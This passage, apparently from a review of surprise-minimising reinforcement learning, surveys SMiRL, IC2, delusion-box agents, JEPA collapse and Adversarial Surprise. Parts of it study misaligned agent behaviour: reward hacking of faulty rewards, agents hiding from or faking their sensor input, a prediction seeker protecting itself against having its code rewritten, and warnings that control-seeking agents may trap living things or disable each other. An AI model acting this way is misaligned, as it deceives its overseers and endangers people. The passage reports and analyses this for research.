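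Furutanpey and Dustdar also tested SMiRL on a 10 × 10 grid with randomly moving butterflies that the agent can catch. This world should have suited it better, because catching butterflies leaves less movement to surprise the agent. SMiRL caught 2.71 butterflies per episode, against 2.29 for a random walker and 4.11 for an agent trained to catch them, so it closed less than a quarter of the gap between those two. Random Network Distillation, which rewards surprise, caught 3.26. Furutanpey and Dustdar were promoting a single reward of their own and ran every rival method on its published default settings, so a better-tuned SMiRL might have caught more.

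Still, the result suggests that a noisy world isn't enough to make a surprise-minimising agent act usefully. In Tetris, blocks pile up, and an agent that neglects them soon faces a board unlike any it has seen before. Uncaught butterflies, however, keep fluttering much as they did, so neglecting them never leads to more surprise.

The choice of environment partly replaces a task reward. In Tetris, disorder and losing are nearly the same thing, because the game is designed so that an untidy board ends it. In Doom, fireballs are both surprising and harmful. But in a game that awarded points for setting off explosions, an agent that minimises surprise would play poorly. Researchers no longer have to write a reward for each game, but they do have to find games whose sources of disorder match what they want the agent to resist.

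This may matter less outside games. An animal's surroundings threaten its body in many ways, and falls, injuries and starvation are all disruptive. But an animal would still satisfy the objective by staying in a well-stocked burrow.

### What counts as a surprise, and for how long

The designer also decides which features of the world go into the density. The humanoid's state contains its joint rotations and the velocities of its body parts, but not its position, so walking at a steady pace soon becomes familiar. If the state included the distance travelled, every step forwards would take the humanoid somewhere new, and standing still would earn more reward. Berseth and colleagues suggest that designers use this to specify a task, by choosing what the agent can observe. An agent that can itself choose what to observe may avoid a surprise by looking away from it.

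For images and joint readings, the density is usually a separate bell curve for each feature, with its own mean and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. If the new reading of feature $i$ lies $z_i$ standard deviations from its mean, the reward, apart from a constant, is

$$r = -\sum_i \log \sigma_i \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i z_i^2$$

The term $\log \sigma_i$ rewards steadiness. If the agent halves the variation $\sigma_i$ in one feature and stays equally typical of its new, narrower range, it gains 1 bit per step. Unless the program sets a minimum for $\sigma_i$, the gain has no upper limit as $\sigma_i$ approaches zero, and a perfectly constant reading would bring more reward than any amount of skill, much as under the familiarity reward $C/E_t$.

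Treating each pixel separately also ignores what the picture shows. Berseth and colleagues therefore tried a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image or other state into a few numbers and rebuild the original from them. Measuring surprise on these numbers improved dodging in Doom and often made the humanoid learn faster. Unlike the density, the network keeps its training between episodes, because a single episode provides too little data.

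If the density weren't reset between episodes, new observations would barely change it after a long history, and a new shelter would remain unfamiliar for a very long time. But a real robot's experience isn't divided into episodes with a reset after each one, and Berseth and colleagues left lifelong surprise minimisation for future work.

The starting history can contain more than the first state. When the researchers started the Tetris history with a picture of a box or a chequerboard, the agent arranged its blocks to resemble the picture. Such a picture gives the agent an initial expectation of the kind that Friston attributes to evolution, but the agent's own experience gradually dilutes it. After nine further boards, a single starting picture makes up only a tenth of the history.

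### Adding surprise minimisation to a task

Designers who have a task reward can add the surprise reward to it:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{SMiRL}}$$

Berseth and colleagues did this with a humanoid learning to walk, and chose the weight $\alpha$ so that the two terms were of similar size. The humanoid fell less often during training and earned more task reward. Starting its history with eight examples of walking reduced the falls further. The drive suits this task because there are many more ways to fall than to walk, so avoiding unfamiliar states rules out many failures at once.

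Later studies found that the benefit depends heavily on $\alpha$, the weight given to the surprise reward. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, simulated a controller that sets energy prices for office workers, who then shift their consumption to cheaper hours. With $\alpha$ at 0.12, the controller reached its best performance after about 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 without the surprise reward. At 0.01 the surprise reward made no clear difference, and from 0.25 upwards the controller's final performance was worse than without it.

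Even at the best weight, the simulated workers used much of their energy just outside the expensive hours. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that these peaks in demand would be bad for the grid on a large scale, but point out that the task reward didn't penalise them. The surprise reward encouraged behaviour that was steady from day to day, which includes a large peak at the same time every day.

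Chen (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Generalization with Surprise Minimization*, tested whether adding a surprise-minimisation reward helps agents handle game levels they haven't seen in training. Chen fitted the density to recent states from many episodes instead of resetting it for each one. In BossFight, where the player dodges lasers against a fairly static background, a simple density raised the score on new levels throughout testing. In CoinRun, where the player runs through a landscape to reach a coin, it lowered the training score and barely changed the score on new levels.

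The camera in CoinRun follows the player, so every step towards the coin changes the whole picture and counts as surprising. This may explain some of the difference. A variational autoencoder made learning much faster on CoinRun's training levels but did not improve performance on new ones. In both games, performance became poor when the surprise term dominated.

The least favourable results come from battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. *Energy-based Surprise Minimization for Multi-Agent Value Factorization* (2020) compares two ways of adding surprise minimisation to QMIX, a method for training a team of agents. The version with SMiRL often settled on poor tactics, and in two of the twelve scenarios it didn't learn at all. The comparison is meant to promote the other version, but it still suggests that adding a surprise reward can do harm. A battle changes the scene whether the team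 wins or loses, so it is hard to see why avoiding change would help the team win.

### Discouraging behaviour that nobody intended

Berseth and colleagues also suggest that the surprise reward could help when the task reward contains a mistake, though they didn't test this. An agent that exploits the mistake will often do something odd, and a penalty for unfamiliar states might discourage that behaviour.

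Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, developed a related idea in much more detail. Designers usually choose a substitute for the real goal because the two are correlated in ordinary behaviour. In traffic with human drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. An agent that maximises the substitute may behave in unusual ways, and the correlation may then no longer hold. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the agent for visiting states and taking actions that are rare under a base policy the designer already has. This improved performance on the real goal in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, and in training a language model from human feedback.

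Their penalty has an important advantage over SMiRL's because the base policy doesn't change when the agent starts to cheat. If a SMiRL agent exploits a mistake from the beginning of an episode, the exploit enters its history and soon becomes its most familiar behaviour, and the surprise reward then favours continuing. Starting the history with many examples of good behaviour would slow this down, but the agent's own states would still accumulate.

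Penalising departures from a fixed reference also discourages genuine improvements. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in small grid worlds. For each of ten training runs, the researchers checked whether any weight on a penalty like Laidlaw's would rank the desired policy above both a safe starting policy and one that exploits the reward. In many cases, no such weight existed.

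Suppose, for example, that the safe policy scores 10 on the faulty reward. A genuine improvement scores 12 and lies at a distance of 4 from the safe policy, while an exploit scores 30 and lies at a distance of 8. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the improvement beats the safe policy only if $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and beats the exploit only if $\lambda$ is above 4.5.

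## Agents that avoid looking or alter what they see

A surprise-minimising agent responds to disorder in the world only if it can sense that disorder. In Tetris the whole board is always in view, but a robot with a camera can usually turn away. An objective computed from the robot's images gives the same score to a calm world and to a calm view of a chaotic one.

### Hiding from moving particles

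Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Information is Power* (2021), using a simulated world called TwoRoom. A wall divides a grid of 5 × 5 squares into an empty room and a busy one, where two particles bounce off the walls. The agent sees only the 3 × 3 squares around it. It can move, wait or "tag" particles within its view, which stops them permanently.

SMiRL's density normally covers the full state of the world. Rhinehart and colleagues gave SMiRL only these partial images, and the agent often stayed in the empty room and left the particles moving. On average it stopped 25% of them, compared with 61% for an agent that picked its actions at random.

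On average, the surprise-minimising agent had 27% of the particles in view, almost the same as the random agent's 28%, so the time it spent looking is weaker evidence of hiding. The number of particles it left untagged is a clearer sign of neglect.

### What to minimise instead

The remedy is to measure surprise on the agent's beliefs about the world, including the parts it can't currently see. The two ways to do this favour different behaviour.

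In an invented example, a single particle jumps at random to one of eight squares at every step. The agent can hide in another room, watch from a spot where it sees all eight squares, or stop the particle. The table leaves out the agent's own position and the steps it needs to reach the particle.

| Behaviour | Entropy of the images (bits) | Average entropy of the belief (bits) | Entropy of the latent states visited (bits) |
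|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Watching | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Stopping the particle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The latent states are the model's description of the world, which here is just the particle's square. An agent can minimise the entropy of its images by hiding the particle or stopping it, and hiding is easier because it requires no search. To minimise belief entropy, the agent has to know where the particle is, but it can let the particle keep jumping. Only minimising latent-visitation entropy, the entropy of the latent states visited over time, favours stopping the particle over hiding it or letting it jump.

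Rhinehart and colleagues illustrate the difference between three objectives with an agent in a landscape with trees, changing weather and a goat. An agent rewarded for steady images looks for a spot where little changes unpredictably. An agent rewarded for certainty in its beliefs finds the goat and makes the surroundings predictable, but doesn't resist changes it can foresee. An agent rewarded for reducing latent-visitation entropy builds a fence around the goat and a house to keep out the weather.

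### From images to beliefs

Their method, IC2 ("intrinsic control via information capture"), gets its beliefs from a latent state-space model, a group of neural networks that turns the history of images and actions into a probability distribution over latent states $z$. One network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, another corrects the prediction when a new image arrives, and a third rebuilds the image from the latent state. When a particle leaves the agent's view, the images no longer show where it is, so a good model's belief about its position spreads out.

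If $q_t(z)$ is the belief at step $t$ and $\bar{q}_t(z)$ is the average of the beliefs so far in the episode, the reward is

$$r_t = -D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, \bar{q}_t) = \mathbb{E}_{q_t}[\log \bar{q}_t(z)] + H(q_t)$$

The first term, which Rhinehart and colleagues call niche creation, is SMiRL's reward applied to beliefs. Its average over an episode is roughly the negative of the latent-visitation entropy, the quantity they set out to minimise. The second term is meant to encourage exploration by rewarding uncertain beliefs.

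Taken literally, this bonus allows the dark-room solution again. The average reward is roughly the belief entropy minus the latent-visitation entropy. In the example, the reward is −3 bits for watching and 0 for either stopping the particle or hiding. Hiding scores 0 because the agent's belief stays equally vague and never changes. An agent trained with an exact version of IC2 could therefore hide and remain permanently uncertain about the particle.

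The actual agent didn't, possibly because its model approximated each belief with only five samples. While a particle is out of view, so few samples would tend to wander instead of spreading out evenly, and the reward penalises that change.

### Nine agents in four worlds

Rhinehart and colleagues also used a larger version of TwoRoom, a 15 × 15 grid with five particles, where the agent saw a 5 × 5 area at a time. The third world was a 3D room where the agent could freeze a bouncing box or trap it against a wall. The last was a Doom arena where the agent turned on the spot and shot approaching monsters.

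The experiments compared IC2 with several other drives. The certainty agent minimised belief entropy. The information-gain agent sought images that made its belief more certain than the model had predicted. The empowerment agent estimated its empowerment from an image. An "oracle" agent shows roughly what is achievable. In the first three worlds it used the objects' true positions, and in Doom it trained on the game's score.

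The first number in each cell measures how much the agent controlled, and the second how much it had in view. Each is an average over 150 test episodes, 50 from each of three training runs.

| Agent | TwoRoom: stopped / in view (%) | Large TwoRoom: stopped / in view (%) | 3D room: box captured / in view (%) | Doom: kills / monsters in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95 / 66 | 58 / 46 | 73 / 67 | 28.2 / 0.94 |
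| Niche creation plus information gain | 92 / 94 | 67 / 50 | 84 / 88 | 0.0 / 1.16 |
| Niche creation | 50 / 46 | 0 / 0 | 39 / 1 | 10.0 / 0.75 |
| Certainty | 6 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 29 / 16 | 7.2 / 0.92 |
| Information gain | 0 / 55 | 26 / 23 | 57 / 54 | 0.2 / 1.15 |
| SMiRL | 25 / 27 | 11 / 9 | 46 / 20 | 7.6 / 0.89 |
| Empowerment | 0 / 46 | 0 / 0 | 49 / 22 | 16.2 / 0.86 |
| Random actions | 61 / 28 | 27 / 14 | 54 / 16 | 14.2 / 0.90 |
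| Oracle | 98 / 91 | 89 / 46 | 95 / 96 | 28.0 / 0.80 |

IC2 is the only drive that clearly beat random actions in all four worlds. In Doom, it also came close to the oracle on the game's own score, with 2,506 points against 2,551, while the random agent got 2,114 and SMiRL 1,919. It did less well in the large grid, where the entropy of the particles' positions was 3.13, compared with 3.40 for the random agent and 1.02 for the oracle. This suggests that IC2 stopped many of the particles late in the episode.

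The results support IC2 better than they support the theory. Niche creation is the most direct version of latent-visitation entropy, yet it did worse than random actions in every environment, and in the large grid it never saw a particle. In Doom, the niche-creation agent shot the monsters in sight and then avoided looking elsewhere by alternating left and right turns, which kept its view on the area it had just cleared.

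The certainty agent's behaviour is harder to explain. Rhinehart and colleagues say that minimising belief entropy is equivalent to maximising information gain, so this agent should have watched the particles. In the small grid it had 1% of them in view, against 55% for the information-gain agent. Its model probably didn't represent unseen particles well enough for losing sight of them to make its belief uncertain.

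Adding information gain to niche creation helped in three worlds, but in Doom the combined agent killed nothing. Like the agent driven by information gain alone, it tended to keep a nearby monster in view. In the 3D room, the combined agent trapped the box against the wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that this movement gave the agent more information to gain.

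### What the model leaves out

An object affects the IC2 agent's behaviour only if the model represents it. Rhinehart and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that never encounters a moving object, or can't represent it, might stay still, so they train a second policy solely to explore. Its reward is the disagreement among seven versions of the prediction network, which tends to be large in situations where the model has had little training.

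In every round, the exploration and control policies each play 20 episodes. The model trains on all of them, but the control policy learns only from its own. The control policy's drive to stop the particles therefore depends on the exploration policy, which has nearly the opposite drive, giving the model training data on the particles.

### Stopping whatever moves

In TwoRoom, a particle that no longer moves counts as a success. If the moving thing were an animal or a person, the same success would mean injuring or confining it. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that without safeguards such an agent may trap or destroy living things, unless it estimates that cooperating with them would reduce its future uncertainty more. They add that several such robots in one place would probably learn to disable each other.

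Better learning wouldn't remove this behaviour, because a better IC2 agent would come closer to the oracle, which stops nearly everything. In Doom, the kill count measures how well the agent makes its surroundings predictable.

A designer could leave people out of the model, but then the agent would have no reason to avoid knocking them over. Minimising belief entropy is a milder objective because a dog that walks the same route every day causes little uncertainty, but the agent would still have a reason to tie up an unpredictable dog.

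### The delusion box

An agent that can edit its sensor readings doesn't even need a dark room. The input-rewriting device that Ring and Orseau imagined, which they call a delusion box, sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and a short program $d_t$ for the box, and receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

where $o^e_t$ is what it would otherwise have observed. At the start, the program passes everything through unchanged.

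Their idealised agents consider every computer program that could be generating their observations. They give each program $q$ a prior weight $\rho(q)$ and discard any program that an observation contradicts. They then choose the actions with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run such an agent, but the idealisation rules out failures caused by poor learning.

The prediction-seeking agent earns a point for each correct prediction. It always predicts the observation to which it assigns the most weight, and it counts points from each of the next $m$ steps equally.

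The argument is that the agent will use the box because it may need fewer errors to learn that the box exists than to learn how its world works. Each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so learning that the true program is $q$ takes at most about $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ errors. Suppose the true program has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, and all programs that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of $2^{-20}$. The agent may then need about 1,000 errors to learn the true program, but only about 20 to conclude that there is a box. It can then program the box to output endless zeros and avoid the remaining 980 or so errors.

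Ring and Orseau derive a threshold for a related agent that seeks rewards between 0 and 1. It switches to the box, at the latest, when the probability that the box exists exceeds

$$\frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is its average reward without the box. The same reasoning applies to the prediction seeker if $\bar{r}$ is its share of correct predictions. An agent that is right half the time switches by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box. One that is right 99% of the time might wait until it is 99% sure, because it has little to gain.

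### How much the argument assumes

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as sure about the box as their argument requires. This is a strong assumption for a prediction seeker, because trying unfamiliar devices causes prediction errors. Such an agent might settle in a quiet corner long before it finds the box. The argument would then fail, but only because the agent had already found the dark-room solution.

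Using the box also carries no penalty or risk. Ring and Orseau change this in the second half of the paper, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. If it turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and leaves the box switched off, the original observations and the prediction errors return, so the prediction seeker has a reason to protect itself.

But the prediction seeker can't watch for danger while the box replaces everything it sees. A reward seeker has less of a problem because it can fake the reward signal and leave the rest of its observations alone. Ring and Orseau call the prediction seeker's choice a "cruel dilemma", because information that would help it live longer also brings prediction errors. They think it may well choose the box. An agent that looks far enough ahead might make its surroundings safe first, which could be worse for everyone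 else.

### An agent that wants to know

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent tries to eliminate as many candidate programs as possible by some distant future step. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the programs that still fit its history $h$. If the agent uses the box to replace its observations with zeros, it learns nothing about the world behind the box. With the box always on, $\rho(h)$ can never fall below the combined weight of all the programs that contain a box. To reduce it further, the agent has to look at the real observations.

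The argument covers only a version of the agent that already knows the true program when it plans, but Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for a general AI.

Noise is a problem for this conclusion. In their set-up, maximising knowledge means maximising the entropy of the observations. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that seeking entropy is the same as seeking information only in deterministic environments, and that noise distracts an entropy-seeking agent.

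*AIXIjs* (2017) reports an experiment in a grid world with a noisy tile next to the starting square. Two entropy-seeking agents stayed to watch the noise and stopped exploring, while a third agent, which sought information gain, explored normally. An entropy-seeking agent would also have a reason to use the delusion box if the box could draw random numbers, because the agent could then produce its own noise to watch.

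### Judging the world through a model

Another reply, proposed by Hibbard in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, is to keep the goal but have the agent calculate its utility from a model of the environment, not directly from its observations. An agent that wants the particles to stop would then gain nothing from a fake picture of stationary particles, because its model would include the box and predict that the real particles are still moving.

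Hibbard accepts that this requires an accurate model, but answers that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

IC2 calculates its reward from a model that learns from images. The model can be good in every other respect and still treat a recording as the real room if its training images never showed what happens when the agent switches the recording off. The reward would then be as high as if the agent had stopped every particle.

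### When the encoder discards everything

IC2's model has to rebuild each image, so it can't drop a visible particle from its latent state without making errors. But rebuilding images also uses capacity on details such as the texture of the floor. Many recent world models, which predict the results of actions so that a robot can plan, avoid this by predicting only the next embedding, the list of numbers into which an encoder compresses an image. This design is called a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The encoder $f$ turns image $o_t$ into $z_t = f(o_t)$, and a predictor $g$ trains together with it to reduce

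$$\lVert g(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

If the encoder gives every image the same embedding and the predictor always outputs that embedding, the prediction error is zero. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, points out that this is the global minimum of the error. This failure, called representation collapse, has the same effect as covering the camera, but it happens inside the network. An agent rewarded for predicting such embeddings would get the maximum reward in any room.

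The training objective rewards moves towards collapse from the start. If the encoder halves every number in its embeddings and the predictor adjusts to match, the error falls to a quarter, although the embeddings contain as much information as before.

Most of these world models learn from recorded data and then plan towards a goal image, so they have no drive of their own. They matter here because their designers have had to close the same loophole. Four established safeguards are:

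- The predictor aims at embeddings from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which the prediction error doesn't adjust directly. V-JEPA 2 does this, but *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) warns that such a copy doesn't guarantee against collapse by itself.
- DINO-WM uses an encoder trained beforehand on about 142 million images and never changes it. The encoder can't collapse, but it can't adapt to a new environment either.
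- TD-MPC2, according to *stable-worldmodel* (2026), also trains a reward predictor, so the embeddings have to keep whatever affects the reward. This requires a task.
- PLDM penalises embeddings that vary too little or whose numbers duplicate each other. Its full objective has seven terms, which are hard to balance.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reduced the objective to two terms, the prediction error and a penalty called SIGReg. The penalty pushes the embeddings of many images toward a round, bell-shaped cloud. To compute it, the program projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far each projection is from a bell curve. If every image has the same embedding, each projection is a single point, so the penalty is large.

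LeWorldModel's success rate on a block-pushing task was 18% higher than PLDM's, and it planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. However, it did worse than both on the simplest test, a navigation task also called Two-Room but with no moving particles. Maes and colleagues suggest that such a simple world has too little variety to fill the cloud.

*VJEPA* (2026) shows that a constant encoder can't be optimal for the paper's probabilistic objective, but the theorem assumes that the prediction targets are diverse, and keeping them diverse is much of the difficulty in preventing collapse.

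### Varied, predictable and useless

Even a varied embedding may omit information a robot needs. In *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) added a different background picture to each recorded episode of a simulated robot arm moving a cube. The picture stayed the same throughout an episode, and the arm and cube behaved as before, but LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 74% to 52%.

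Its embeddings now mainly identified the background. Chen and colleagues call this static collapse. Encoding the background satisfies both terms of the objective because the background varies between episodes and is perfectly predictable within each one. Predictive information has the same weakness. With 1,024 equally common backgrounds, recognising the background in one frame gives 10 bits of information about the next frame, none of which concerns the cube.

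The remedy makes the background useless for part of the training. The model must pick the true next frame out from among other frames of the same episode, which all share one background. The program gives partial credit for frames with similar motion. This raised the success rate to 78% with the added backgrounds and from 14% to 54% on LIBERO-Object, another set of robot tasks. It made little difference on four other tests.

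Hu replaces the prediction error in the encoder's training altogether. The encoder learns to pick out, from a batch of images, one that came later in the same recording. A constant encoder can only guess, so it no longer has the best score. The method, called Sense, also uses a distance that depends on direction:

$$d(x \to y) = \sum_i \max(0,\, y_i - x_i)$$

The distance from one state to another can therefore be short even when the distance back is long. In one test world, a robot can slide a cup or tip it over. A tipped cup never stands up again in the recordings, so training increases the distance from tipped to upright. Hu tested whether such distances separate irreversible events from reversible ones in four small worlds. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Sense scored between 0.95 and 1.00, and LeWorldModel between 0.39 and 0.59.

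However, the recordings came from random actions, so if a robot could undo something but never did so in them, Sense would tend to treat it as irreversible.

*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) keeps the prediction error and adds a network that predicts the action from the embeddings before and after it. If the embedding were constant, this network could do no better than predict the average action every time. On a version of the cube task without the extra backgrounds, the model succeeded 84% of the time, against 59% for one with SIGReg. Chen and colleagues got 74% from LeWorldModel on the same task, so the size of the advantage depends on the set-up.

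Ivashkov and colleagues also trained a model with no safeguard, which planned much worse but rarely collapsed completely. In the block-pushing task, a linear readout of its embeddings explained 29% of the variation in the agent's position, compared with 99% with action guessing.

Guessing actions only requires the encoder to keep information about what the robot can affect. In a toy world with one dot that the actions moved and another that moved at random, the encoder ignored the random dot. This avoids the noisy-television problem, much as the features in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module do. But a robot may also need to notice a car it can't control. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder may discard information that later tasks need, but they consider this "a feature rather than a bug".

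## Combining surprise seeking with surprise minimisation

An agent that minimises surprise can get stuck in a dark room, and one that seeks surprise can get stuck in front of a noisy television. An agent with both drives might avoid both traps, but a designer can't just add the two rewards together. If the agent's density gives an observation probability $p$, seeking surprise earns $-\log p$ and minimising it earns $\log p$. With weights $a$ and $b$, the sum is

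$$-a\log p + b\log p = (b-a)\log p$$

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that a weighted sum of a reward for surprise and a reward for minimising it is one of the original rewards on a different scale, or zero if the weights are equal. Designers therefore have to keep the two drives separate, for example by alternating between them.

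### How strongly noise attracts a novelty seeker

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, calculated how badly pure novelty seeking can fail. They consider an agent that sees images $o$ of a hidden state $s$. A state can produce many different images, as a room with flashing lights does, but no two states can produce the same image. The entropy of the images then splits into two parts:

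$$H(o) = H(s) + \mathbb{E}_s[h_s]$$

Here $h_s$ is the noise entropy of state $s$, meaning the entropy of the images it produces. An agent can raise $H(o)$ by visiting more states or by staying where the images are noisy. If it can divide its time freely, the best share for state $i$ is

$$\mu_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

With one silent state and one noisy state with 3 nats of entropy, the agent spends about 95% of its time in the noisy one. If all of a state's images are equally likely, $e^{h_i}$ is the number of images. So the agent spreads its time evenly over images rather than places. Ten pixels that flicker at random between black and white can show 1,024 images. In a building with 1,000 silent rooms and one such screen, the agent would spend about half its time at the screen.

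An agent that minimises $H(o)$ goes to the state with the least noise and stays there, which is the dark-room solution.

Learning more about the noise doesn't remove the agent's attraction to it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with a display and an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine or play with the display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display blank from then on. The display shows random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows, so the agent can learn nothing from it.

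Both choices bring 2 bits of surprise at the first step. After that, the active display brings 1 bit every other step and the blank one brings none. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore always plays, however much weight it gives to the future. An agent rewarded for empowerment also plays, because the buttons change the digits. In a separate world with three states, an agent that maximises the entropy of the states it visits picks a random state from which it learns nothing and stays there.

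### Two policies in one body

Fickinger and colleagues' remedy, Adversarial Surprise, puts two policies in charge of the same body. Explore acts for a fixed number of steps, then Control does, and they keep alternating until the episode ends. Control's reward is SMiRL's, $\log p_\theta(o_t)$, except that the density covers images instead of full states. Explore receives the negative of whatever Control earns on its next turn:

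$$\max_{\text{Explore}}\;\min_{\text{Control}}\; \mathbb{E}[S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_k]$$

Here $S_i$ is the surprise of the $i$th image in Control's turn, which lasts $k$ steps. Explore gets no reward for surprises during its own turn, so to earn any it has to leave the body somewhere that Control can't quickly reduce the surprise.

In practice, Fickinger and colleagues counted only the second half of Control's turn, so that Control could accept some surprise on the way to a calmer place. Control's total surprise therefore depends on how far away that place is. Suppose Control has 32 steps, each noisy image brings 3 bits of surprise, and each image in a quiet room brings 0.1. If Explore leaves the body four steps from the quiet room, Control gets there before the counting starts, and the total is 1.6 bits. If the quiet room is 20 steps away, four of the 16 counted steps are still noisy, and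 the total is 13.2 bits. Explore therefore gains little from leaving the body at a television beside a quiet room, although a pure novelty seeker would stay and watch it.

The designer has to choose how long the turns last. Turns of 8 to 16 steps worked best in a small grid world, whereas in the Atari games Explore's turns lasted 64 steps and Control's lasted 128.

### What the coverage theorem guarantees

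Fickinger and colleagues prove that this game makes the agent cover its world, in a limited sense. They define a dark room as any state with the lowest noise entropy, and assume that:

- no two states can produce the same image
- from every state, Control can reach some dark room with certainty in exactly $T$ steps, the length of its turn
- every state has a dark room within $T$ steps in both directions, there and back.

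If both policies play as well as possible, every state then lies within $T$ steps of one that the agent visits.

The proof uses the split of $H(o)$ into two parts. Control always ends its turn in a dark room, so the noise term is the same wherever Explore leaves the body. Explore can therefore raise the entropy only by increasing $H(s)$, which means making Control end up in as many different dark rooms as possible. The television no longer helps Explore, because Control leaves it before its turn ends.

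"Within $T$ steps" can be a weak guarantee, though. Suppose a world has a single dark room and everything else is at most 32 steps away. An agent that ends every turn in that room satisfies the theorem with $T = 32$, even if it never goes anywhere else. The second assumption is also demanding, since a robot whose wheels sometimes slip can't be certain of arriving anywhere in an exact number of steps. The theorem covers ideal players, so it doesn't show that two neural networks will learn to play this way.

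### Shutting the door

The contest is clearest in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, set up with a noisy room and a dark room joined by a door. The agent starts in the noisy room with the door open, and the door's position changes between episodes. Control acts for 32 steps, then Explore for 32, then Control again.

At first the agent wanders at random. Then Control learns to find the door and go to the dark room. Explore responds by taking the body back to the point in the noisy room farthest from the door, so that Control can't return before the counting starts. In the last phase, Control goes to the dark room on its first turn and locks the door from inside, which makes it harder for Explore to get out.

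Locking the door takes more foresight than walking into the dark room. Control locks it to prevent surprise on its next turn, which comes after 32 steps in which it cannot move the body. A SMiRL agent can also learn to walk into the dark room, but it has no reason to lock the door because nothing will force it out again.

However, the agent ends up alone in an empty, locked room, which is a more thorough version of the dark-room solution. Shutting the door would be useful if it protected a robot from a fire, but here it only keeps out flashing lights. Locking it also works against the design's other purpose, because the better Control gets at keeping the body inside, the less of the world Explore can reach.

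A similar world with a switch that stops the lights from changing gives better evidence of useful control, because pressing the switch removes the noise from the room. Agents trained with Random Network Distillation never learned to press it. Adversarial Surprise pressed it about as often as SMiRL, and more often when the researchers reset the density after each pair of turns. The reset removes the advantage of returning to familiar places, so Control has a stronger incentive to make its current surroundings predictable.

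In a larger test with four rooms, Adversarial Surprise visited all four over the course of training, and more rooms per episode than the other methods. SMiRL stayed in the dark rooms or turned to face a wall, and Random Network Distillation got stuck on the noise.

### From play to game scores

Fickinger and colleagues also trained agents on four Atari games and a Doom scenario without showing them the score, then measured their scores. Adversarial Surprise did best in Doom, Berzerk, Assault and Space Invaders, where it learned to shoot enemies or hide from them. SMiRL did best in Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The researchers ran each method six times and plotted only the best three runs, so these are best-case results.

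Zhao and colleagues compared Adversarial Surprise with their own method, MOSS. They trained simulated robots without a task for 2 million steps, then gave them 100,000 steps to learn one of 12 tasks. MOSS beat both Adversarial Surprise policies on 11 of the 12, although each of those policies had 2 million steps of its own. In four-legged walking, MOSS scored 635, while the two policies scored 353 and 337. The simulated worlds are deterministic and have no outside disturbances, so they are poorly suited to Adversarial Surprise, which was designed for noise.

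MOSS is simpler than Adversarial Surprise because it uses one network. The network receives a list of numbers that selects a skill. The numbers are positive for skills that seek surprise and negative for skills that minimise it. The agent seeks surprise in the first half of every episode and minimises it in the second. MOSS performed poorly when Zhao and colleagues used the same range for both halves, presumably because the network's input no longer indicated which reward applied.

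Minimising surprise seems to help even in these calm worlds. A version of MOSS that only sought surprise scored 460 in four-legged walking, though it did about as well as MOSS when a two-legged robot had to run. That version's performance also dropped when the researchers randomly disturbed 30% of the robot's actions, while MOSS was almost unaffected. In two Doom scenarios, MOSS scored about 10% and 23% higher than a version that only minimised surprise.

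Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the agent switches halfway through the episode regardless of what is happening. For example, a robot in a burning kitchen would still spend the first half looking for surprises.

### Letting the agent choose a direction

The method in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* does respond to the world. At the start of each episode, the agent of Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues chooses whether to minimise or maximise surprise, and it keeps to that choice until the episode ends. It uses a bandit algorithm, named after the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm picks the direction with the highest value of

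$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

where $Q$ is the average score of that direction so far, $N$ is the number of times the agent has chosen it, $t$ is the number of episodes and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours neglected directions. Suppose minimising has averaged 0.5 over 80 episodes and maximising has averaged 0.3 over 20. With $c = \sqrt{2}$, the values are 0.84 and 0.98, so the agent tries maximising again.

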